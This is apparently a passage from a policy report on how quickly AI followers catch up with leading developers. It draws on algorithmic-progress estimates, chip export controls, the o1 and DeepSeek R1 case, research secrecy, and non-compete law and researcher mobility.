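The compute needed to reach a given ability also keeps falling as methods and data improve. This is called algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from the data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

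Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the study behind ECI, found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about sixfold a year by its main method and about tenfold when it compared individual models. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of ability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. It estimates that the compute needed falls about 60-fold a year, which means it halves about every two months.

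Summaries of this research differ almost as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2-fold to 6-fold a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3-fold to 60-fold. Epoch AI collected the main estimates, and its best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

The range is so wide partly because few developers publish how much compute they use. With so few models to compare, a difference between two companies can look like progress over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that difference were all progress over time, it would mean a fivefold reduction in compute in a month, or 244-million-fold in a year. Some of the statistical studies have a related weakness, because they assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill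 has argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate of growth could be as much as nine times slower than one of the estimates.

### How long a follower should need

We can use these rates to calculate how far behind a follower should be. Suppose the leader reaches a new ability, and the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. If the follower's compute stays the same, it has to wait until the ability takes a tenth as much compute to reach. If the compute required halves every eight months, the wait is 8 × log₂(10) months, or about 27 months.

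But the follower is also buying chips. If its compute grows fourfold a year while the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 2.8-fold, the combined effect is equivalent to its compute growing about 11-fold a year. It then reaches the leader's old capability after about 11 months. The table repeats the calculation for the faster rates.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Delay if the follower's compute stays fixed | Delay if it grows fourfold a year |
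|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, rounded to a halving every 8 months | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 11 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 15 months | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

On general tests in mid-2026, open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the leading models. The 2024 rate implies a lag of 11 months, so if that rate is right, something else must be helping followers. The faster rates imply a lag close to the measured one.

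Even then, followers rely on other developers' work. The calculation assumes that the follower can use each improvement in methods as soon as anyone finds it, which it could hardly do without copying. Some of the measured fall in cost may also come from followers training on the outputs of stronger models, though some studies tried to exclude models trained this way and still found rapid progress.

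DeepSeek's R1 shows more directly that general progress isn't enough. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's o1, although the o1 figure is a rough guess. R1 came out 130 days after the first closed model to reach the same score. In that time, algorithmic progress at the 2024 rate would have cut the compute needed by about 31%. Even a 60-fold yearly rate would have cut it by only 77%, less than the 90% difference between R1 and o1. Unless the o1 figure is far too high, DeepSeek must have made up the rest through its own research or by learning from others.

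### Better methods help the leader too

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) how more efficient methods help the leader as well as followers. Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10. Only the leader can develop an ability that takes 100 units. If better methods reduce the compute needed to 10 units, the follower can develop it too, which they call the access effect. But the leader can now do with 100 units what would once have taken 1,000, so it may reach an ability that nobody had before, which they call the performance effect.

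Developers with the most compute therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and others get them later and more cheaply. Prices fit this pattern, since old abilities become cheap while the best model stays expensive. Extra compute helps the leader less where there is little left to improve. Once a model transcribes speech almost perfectly, for example, more compute won't make its transcripts much better, and followers can catch up completely.

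Some methods help the leader more than the follower because they save more compute at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the older design it replaced. The older design would have needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^15 calculations, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 30 times as many calculations. If the benefit keeps growing at that pace, a leader with ten times the follower's compute gains about 2.6 times as much as the follower when both switch to the transformer. The tenfold gap between them then becomes a 26-fold gap, measured by the compute the older design would have needed to match their results.

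The study attributes 88% of the efficiency gains in its model, measured logarithmically, to changes whose benefit depends on how much compute is used. That share is uncertain because the study extrapolated from experiments of at most about 10^18 calculations to runs 100,000 times as large. But if it is roughly right, much of the efficiency progress that researchers have measured happened because developers kept using more compute. A follower whose compute stopped growing would then see smaller savings than the table assumes, and would wait longer than the 27 months estimated at the 2024 rate.

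*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also ties progress to compute, but through the experiments that lead to better methods. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. The model describes the field as a whole, but a single follower with too little compute for its own experiments can still use what others have learned from theirs.

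### Is the compute gap growing?

In April 2026 Epoch AI guessed that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers hadn't changed much, which would help explain why the gap in ability hadn't either. The gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, had recently said that the gap between American and Chinese AI might be widening.

American developers have since made plans that few others could afford. OpenAI's internal forecast, cited by Epoch AI, shows its data-centre capacity rising from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than 10 in 2027. OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year and Anthropic's quadrupling, while the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year covered by Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the number of chips they get per dollar has stayed steady, the two companies are taking a growing share of the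 world's supply.

Chinese developers have much less revenue to pay for compute. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Some can draw on profits from other businesses, but that is harder for specialists such as Moonshot and Zhipu.

Even when algorithms improve quickly, small differences in compute growth soon affect how long a follower takes to catch up. Suppose the leader starts with ten times the follower's compute, and over a year the leader's compute grows fourfold while the follower's doubles. The leader then has twenty times as much. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls tenfold a year and the follower's compute keeps doubling annually, the follower will take another 12 months to match what the leader can do at the end of that year. It would take about seven months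 if its compute also grew fourfold a year.

### The November 2026 export rule

Chinese developers can't always buy more chips even when they have the money. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Policy hasn't always moved in one direction. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to export certain chips. In May, BIS guidance (2026) confirmed that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. But a Chinese developer could still rent chips in another company's data centre abroad.

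A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such rentals. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre receiving them will provide "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide such compute have 90 days to get a licence. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions.

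The threshold is low for a frontier developer, at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, first sold in 2022, counts for about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips of the same speed to train V3 in 2024. A developer can't stay under the threshold by spreading its work over several linked data centres, because the rule adds their compute together.

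Unless the user is an American company, the rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the American government considers the risk of diversion to China higher than normal. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports an exemption for systems that online retailers and social media companies use. Large Chinese internet companies may therefore be able to keep some of their overseas compute, though not for training frontier models.

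Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu missed the planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American developers had become better at preventing others from training on their models' outputs. The new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. These accounts come from unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans, and Moonshot has not lost all its overseas compute.

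A longer interval between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to the front as the last. Suppose a developer is three months behind on the day of each release. If it releases a model every six months, it will be nine months behind just before the next release and six months behind on average. If it releases one every 12 months, those figures rise to 15 and nine months.

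The rule could also increase the leaders' supply of chips. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are already approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. If those customers include frontier developers, the chips that followers lose will go to the leaders.

China's Foreign Ministry called the restrictions "typical economic coercion", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. The Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect and left the dispute over chips unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

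Zhipu has responded by trying to get more out of a smaller model. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, Zhipu will have made up for part of its shortage of compute, but American developers may be able to use a similar design in their larger models.

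### Can China make its own chips?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is far behind Nvidia in both quantity and quality. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's total output would equal about 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's about 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, that figure reaches only 6%.

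The most pressing shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei has relied partly on stockpiles of foreign memory and smuggled supplies, and Epoch AI expects it to use up the stockpiles this year. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China made in 2028, its output that year would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

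As Chinese factories make more memory, the weaker processors will become the larger problem. American controls keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China, and Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer does. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first AI chip to use the technique won't arrive until 2030, while Nvidia plans to stack circuits in 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

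Huawei's chips are more competitive for running models than these figures suggest. A model produces its answer one piece at a time and reads its weights from memory for each piece, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. At assumed prices of $20,000 for the best version of the Ascend 950 and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. Chinese developers could therefore use domestic chips to serve customers and save their Nvidia chips for training.

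Training on Chinese chips is possible but harder. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* says developers will probably prefer Western chips whenever they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips has more bugs and poorer documentation than Nvidia's. Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, but some doubt this, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether it is technically plausible. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's own data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which is slow compared with the American leaders' plans.

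The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is even more pessimistic about Huawei. Its *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that a hundredfold increase from Huawei's 2026 level would give it almost four times Nvidia's 2026 output. Still, nobody expects growth anywhere near that fast.

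The think tank makes a stronger argument about imports. It calculates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so by Epoch AI's figures those imports would provide more computing power than Huawei would produce in three years at its 2026 rate. For the next few years, China's supply of compute will probably depend more on what Washington allows Chinese companies to buy and rent than on how quickly Huawei improves.

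## Secrecy and the spread of research ideas

A developer with much less compute than the leader depends on what it can learn from other people's research. Economists use "spillover" to mean knowledge that one company pays for and others use for free. In the catch-up equation, spillovers are part of s, the share of the gap that a follower closes each year by learning from the leader. If the leader's secrecy lowered s from 0.75 to 0.5, the gap would settle at 12 points instead of 8, or about ten months of the leader's progress instead of seven.

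### What a developer can hide

The owner of a closed model can keep secret its architecture (the design of the network), its training data and its recipe (the order and settings of the training stages). It can also withhold knowledge of failed experiments that would save a rival from repeating them. Since reasoning models appeared, owners can also hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A rival could study that text to see how the model solves problems, or use it to train its own model.

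Selling a model reveals some of what its developer keeps secret. Any customer can see what the model does well, where it fails and how long it takes. Speed is a clue to size and running cost, because larger models usually need more time for each word. Epoch AI infers from speed that OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the full-sized ones. Price is a weaker clue than speed, since a developer may be selling at a large profit or at a loss. Outsiders can often estimate training compute as well, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

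Rivals also learn from a release that such a model can be built, which may be the most important thing they learn. Suppose a company sees ten equally plausible ways to build a new kind of model. Each costs $10 million to try, success would be worth $300 million, and the company thinks there is only a 20% chance that one of the ten works. The first attempt then has a 2% chance of success, so it is worth $6 million on average, less than it costs, and the company has no reason to start. If a competitor then sells such a model, and one of the ten methods must be the right one, the first attempt has a 10% chance of success and is worth $30 million, even though the company still doesn't know which method works. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had done it.

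### How rivals copied o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, while GPT-4o solved 12%. OpenAI explained that it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, or written working, and published charts in which accuracy rose smoothly with more training and more time to think. It didn't disclose in the announcement how it scored the model's attempts, which problems it used or how much compute it spent. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, for reasons that included "competitive advantage", user experience and its wish to monitor the unaltered text for signs of manipulation.

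Rivals had a lot to gain from copying this. Epoch AI estimated how many times more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to do as well as o1, using a curve fitted to how the scores of OpenAI's models rose with compute. On a set of hard science questions, the answer was about nine. Across several tests and pairs of models, its central estimate is ten, though it could be anywhere from one to a hundred. A developer whose compute grows fourfold a year needs about 20 months to multiply it by ten, whereas reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used for the original model.

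That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of reasoning models, because they also use more compute on every answer. One Claude model wrote 10 to 20 times as much when it reasoned at length. The gains were large in mathematics but close to zero on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI looked at.

DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI released o1, Alibaba did so after 77 days, and Google after 98. DeepSeek released the finished version of its model, R1, after 130 days, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after 165.

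Test scores alone can't show whether reasoning was unusually easy to copy or DeepSeek was already working on it, but its research record suggests some of both. DeepSeek published the learning method behind R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek trained V3, which came out that December, partly on the outputs of an early R1 built on an older base model. So DeepSeek had a working reasoning model before the end of 2024, and 69 days is a very short time to build one from nothing.

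### What the R1 paper gave away

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explained much of what OpenAI had kept to itself. Their method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model answer each question 16 times. A program checks each final answer against the known solution and checks that the working is in the required format. The training software then compares each score with the others for the same question:

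advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. This method simplifies an older one, which trains a second large model to estimate how good each answer should be. Comparing the answers with one another makes that model unnecessary.

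DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero in this way, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable examples, used reinforcement learning, trained it on a selection of good answers, and then used reinforcement learning again.

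DeepSeek also reported in the paper two methods that failed. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning, not only the final answer, but found it hard to define a step or to tell whether one was right. It also tried the kind of search that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go, but text can continue in far more ways than a board game can. The first failure is especially useful for rivals to know about, because OpenAI had published research on rewarding steps in 2023, and Cloutier and colleagues count that paper among the early signs that OpenAI was working on reasoning. A rival that adopted the method because of that paper could have spent months on it, and DeepSeek found that it wasn't worth the extra computation.

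DeepSeek's training method evidently works without a stronger model to imitate. DeepSeek tried it on a small Alibaba model that came out in August 2024, before o1, so the model couldn't have picked up o1's reasoning from the web. After about 10,000 training steps, it solved 22.3% of the AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own finished version. The experiment doesn't show what went into R1, but DeepSeek denies training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

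DeepSeek disclosed only part of its work on R1, and did so in stages. It released the model's weights in January 2025 but has kept its training data private. In September 2025 *Nature* published a longer version of the paper, with more technical detail and, for the first time, a training cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts that cost at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. By then o1 was a year old, so a developer that had waited for the fullest account would have fallen well behind.

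### AlphaFold 2

An earlier case from biology shows how little information a capable team may need to copy a result. In November 2020 Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, at an international contest. DeepMind outlined the method but didn't publish the full details or the code until the following July. By then, researchers led by David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. Epoch AI cites a small academic team's near-reproduction of AlphaFold 2 within seven months as evidence that copying can be fast even when little is public.

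Frontier language models should be harder to copy than AlphaFold 2. Biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures in a public database, so Baker's team didn't have to guess what DeepMind had trained on. The contest also gave everyone the same test, and a university could afford the compute. Leading language-model developers each have private training data and spend billions of dollars on chips. But both followers already knew the subject well. Baker's group had worked on protein structure for many years, and DeepSeek had its own reinforcement-learning method before it saw o1.

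### How long do secrets last?

The best-known argument against secrecy comes from a memo that the engineer Luke Sernau circulated inside Google in early April 2023 (Fortune, 2023). It leaked a month later, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, while saying that they disagreed with it. A moat is whatever protects a company's profits from competitors.

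Sernau looked at what hobbyists and universities had done in a few weeks with LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights had leaked. Vicuna, a version that cost $300 to train, seemed to approach the quality of Google's chatbot. Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce", that people wouldn't pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good, and that giant models were slowing Google down. He also thought secrecy was pointless while researchers kept leaving for competitors.

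The memo was mostly wrong about cheap models. Sernau thought the best of them were already hard to tell from ChatGPT. But on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, no open model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, until July 2024, when Meta, one of the world's richest companies, released the giant Llama 3.1-405B. Hobbyists could adapt LLaMA for a few hundred dollars only because Meta had already paid to train it. Customers have also been very willing to pay for restricted models, as Anthropic's revenue shows.

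Sernau was closer to the truth about ideas. Patel, who rejected the memo in 2023, is one of Cloutier's co-authors on a 2026 account of gaps that open and close in cycles. They write that "Nothing stays secret forever", so the question for them is how long copying takes.

Some people who work on AI safety draw nearly the opposite lesson from o1. In a second-hand account they share, OpenAI had the improvements behind o1 for some time before releasing them, and its staff believed that other leading developers had found something similar when those companies were well behind. The account rests on one unnamed source, so it deserves caution, but it fits the public record fairly well. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising reasoning project called Q*. No rival released a comparable model in the ten months before o1 came out, but several did in the five months after. Rumours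 apparently helped rivals much less than a product that people could use and test.

These two views conflict less than they seem to. The total lead from a discovery is the time the developer holds it before release plus the time rivals then need to copy it. Cloutier and colleagues measure only from release, so their 8.5 months for reasoning excludes however long OpenAI had the method beforehand. Secrecy may have protected the method well until release but poorly afterward.

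A developer can lengthen its lead by delaying a release, but it earns nothing from the product in the meantime and may lose the credit if a rival releases first. If its staff wrongly believe that rivals are about to release the same thing, waiting will seem pointless, and their early release will give those rivals something to copy.

### Why knowing the idea isn't enough

A follower that has read the R1 paper must still make the method work on its own model. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and they began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method worked only when DeepSeek moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more. A follower that tested the idea only on small models could easily have concluded that it was worthless.

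Published training settings also give other developers a good starting point, though the right values may be different for another base model or another set of problems. R1-Zero's scores jumped after 8,200 training steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. DeepSeek limited rewards from a second model, which imitated human preferences, to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage. With more of these steps, R1 tended to get high scores without giving better answers.

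Training R1-Zero also involved generating about 5.3 million answers, many of them thousands of words long, over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each. DeepSeek could do this for a few hundred thousand dollars because it already had a good base model, V3. A company without one would have had to build it first.

A follower that copied the leader's models perfectly would still be behind, because copying takes time. If it needs four months to reproduce a new model exactly, it will be almost 5 ECI points behind the frontier when it finishes, assuming the frontier keeps advancing at its recent pace.

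### Who still publishes

OpenAI could build its GPT models on Google's transformer because Google had published the design. Google is now much more careful about what it publishes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considers strategic. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, a DeepMind researcher told the newspaper that they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. Rivals have recently needed about six months to catch up, so by the time an embargoed paper comes out, they may have already worked out most of what is in it. The research firm Zeki suggests that the policy has also made DeepMind less attractive to scientists who want to publish, according to Fortune (2026).

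Other developers have also become more secretive. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training duration of several of their largest models. Of 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without training code and only four had fully open-source code. In 2020, about as many models came with open-source code as without any. Secrecy now extends to evidence about how fast a company is improving. Anthropic redacted much of what the evaluator METR had found most informative in its November 2026 assessment, saying the information could help other developers.

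*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes in the questions and in the list of companies could explain part of the drop, but all six companies with a reported change from the year before scored lower. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

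DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, all of which had released open weights, averaged 30 on this index. Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI averaged about 40, based on the group averages that Wan and colleagues give. These scores don't support a simple contrast between secretive American developers and open Chinese ones. But only 34 of the 100 questions concern how a company built its model, and the rest cover such things as safety tests, usage policies and effects on society. A developer can therefore publish an excellent account of its training method and still get a low score. One paper like R1's probably does more to spread research ideas than dozens of smaller disclosures.

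In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, is quoted as saying that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". Researchers used R1. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told *Nature* in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on it in some way.

The leading American developers can read these papers too, and Epoch AI points out that they still follow the academic literature. It is hard to say how much they have borrowed, because they no longer describe their own training in enough detail. If they learn from Chinese papers while publishing little themselves, spillovers will narrow the gap less than the speed of copying suggests.

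### Theft

Theft could give a follower in a day what would otherwise take months to develop. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the whole model, but would still need chips to run it and would not learn how to build the next one. At the current pace of progress, the stolen model would be out of date within a year. A stolen training recipe might stay useful for longer, but only to someone with enough compute to follow it.

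Model weights have leaked before. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked within a week of its launch on 24 February 2023, and the models that so impressed Sernau soon followed.

An OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October 2026. TechSpot reported that the engineer was accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives, and that OpenAI had seen no sign of anyone gaining access to model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. A recording of executives could reveal plans, such as which methods the company favours, but not the model itself.

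Security measures protect weights better than ideas. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so its weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, and a developer can limit who may copy such a file and watch for unusually large transfers. The formula central to R1's training, by contrast, fits on one line, and everyone who works on such a method has to know it. Google also failed to keep Sernau's memo private. A developer can tell each team only what it needs to know, but its researchers will then repeat one another's failed experiments, much as rival developers do.

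## Researchers who change employer

A developer can keep its model weights secret, but its researchers remember what they learned and may join a rival. Such moves have produced some of the strongest competitors in AI. They have also let the richest developers hire researchers away from everyone else.

### What a paper leaves out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain from experience and can't fully write down. *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (Gilson, 1999) contrasts it with information, which anyone can send round the world at almost no cost. Tacit knowledge spreads best when the person who has it moves.

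Some of what these researchers know is which approaches failed. In the earlier example, a company sees ten plausible ways to build a new kind of model, each costing $10 million to try. If exactly one works and the company tries them in random order, it needs 5.5 attempts on average, or $55 million. If it hires someone whose former employer had already ruled out four of the ten, the average falls to 3.5 attempts, or $35 million. If each attempt takes two months, the new employee also saves the company four months on average, which is a large part of the usual lag between leaders and followers.

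An experienced researcher also knows how to make a method work on a large model. For example, someone who had watched DeepSeek's reinforcement learning fail on small models and then work on larger ones would know not to give up too early.

Judgement about which experiments to try next is the hardest of these skills to pass on, and probably the one that stays useful longest. A researcher who has it remains valuable for years, while the right settings for one training run may be useless two models later.

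### Skill, secrets and non-competes

In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The exact mixture of text used in a training run can qualify. Researchers may take general skills, such as working out why a training run is failing, to any employer. Knowledge of a failed experiment can also be a trade secret, but a former employer will struggle to prove that someone avoided an approach because they remembered it failing.

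For this reason, many employers use non-compete agreements, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor for a period after leaving, usually one or two years. Marx and Fleming, in *Non-compete Agreements*, point out that it is much easier to see where a former employee works than what they reveal there. But a non-compete also stops people from using skills that the employer never taught them. One speech-recognition specialist, with a doctorate and 20 years in the field, told Marx that her last employer had added perhaps 2% to what she knew. After she left, its non-compete reduced her to doing data entry.

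### Silicon Valley, Boston and Michigan

California has refused to enforce non-competes since the 1870s, whereas Massachusetts did enforce them. Gilson argues that this difference helped Silicon Valley outgrow Route 128, the technology district around Boston. In 1965 Route 128 had about three times as many technology jobs as Silicon Valley. By 1975 Silicon Valley had about 15% more than Route 128, and over the next 15 years it created three times as many new technology jobs as Route 128 did.

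AnnaLee Saxenian, whose history of the two regions Gilson relies on, had credited California's open business culture. Gilson thinks the law came first and shaped the culture. Each company would like to hire from its rivals while keeping its own staff, so none will give up non-competes alone, even if all would gain from freer movement. Companies in California didn't face that choice because the state had long refused to enforce non-competes.

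The comparison can't prove that the law mattered, because the two regions differed in other ways. Boston's leading companies made minicomputers, which lost their market to personal computers. Engineers changed jobs and founded companies in Boston too.

Michigan provides a better test. It had banned non-competes since 1905, but in 1985 its legislature repealed the ban as part of a wider reform of antitrust law, apparently by accident, though employment lawyers soon noticed. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) uses the repeal to study how non-competes affect inventors. The paper's 2008 draft describes a sample of 98,468 inventors who had patented before the change in Michigan or in one of ten other states that didn't enforce non-competes. The researchers counted a change of job when an inventor's next patent belonged to a different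 company.

They then compared the change in Michigan with the change in the other states. Suppose moves rise from 10 to 12 per 100 inventors elsewhere but only from 10 to 11 in Michigan. Mobility in Michigan has risen, but it is 8% lower than if Michigan had followed the other states.

Marx and Fleming give the actual relative fall as 8.1%. The 2008 draft put it at 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The effect was stronger for people who specialised in a narrow technical field, as many AI researchers do. The method misses anyone who doesn't patent and some of the moves people make between patents.

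Less movement also seems to mean less invention. *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (Reinmuth and Rockall, 2023) studied many changes in state law and found that after a typical strengthening of non-competes, the share of inventors changing employer fell by 31% within five years and corporate patenting by about 14%. In young technical fields, patenting fell by 32%. Companies also cited other firms' patents less and their own more, as one would expect if less knowledge was passing between them.

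Employers defend non-competes by saying that they won't pay for research if staff can take the results to a rival. In *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei find that stricter enforcement did raise research spending, but patents still fell. These results may not fully apply to frontier AI, where developers keep many of their best methods secret instead of patenting them.

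### The law in 2026

The United States has no federal ban on non-competes. The Federal Trade Commission issued one in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas blocked it that August, according to Foley & Lardner's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026*. The rule's removal took effect on 12 February 2026, according to the official notice quoted by the legal software company Vaquill. The commission can still challenge individual agreements.

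States are changing their non-compete laws in both directions. The law firm Husch Blackwell lists California, Oklahoma, North Dakota, Minnesota, Washington and Wyoming among the states that ban most non-competes. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker, reports that Florida and Kansas made non-competes easier to enforce in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so these changes affect few of the people who build frontier models.

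Google DeepMind is based in London, and British courts enforce non-competes if they are reasonable and protect a legitimate business interest. According to TechSpot, former employees told Business Insider in 2025 that people working on Google's Gemini models often had six-month non-competes and senior researchers year-long ones. Some spend that time on "garden leave", with full pay but no work. Google described its terms as standard for the market, according to heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*.

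AI developers have recently needed about six months to catch up with a rival, so a researcher who waits half a year before joining a new employer may bring knowledge it has already worked out. A year's wait probably removes most of the value of knowing a particular training recipe, but it reduces the value of the researcher's judgement much less.

Non-competes can also drive people away. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, found that after 1985 inventors became more likely to leave Michigan for states that didn't enforce non-competes, especially if their work was influential. One engineer they met had moved from New York after his old employer threatened to sue. He said his non-compete was "the only reason I'm working in California today". Reinmuth and Rockall, who looked at many more changes in the law, found no meaningful rise in migration between states, so Michigan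 may be unusual.

### Companies founded by people who left

Anthropic is the best evidence that departures can end a company's lead. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year with his sister Daniela and other former colleagues, several of whom had worked on GPT-3. Within about three years it briefly had the top-ranked model, and in 2026 it passed OpenAI in revenue. Its experience may also have helped it copy OpenAI's work quickly. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement, long before it released its own reasoning model.

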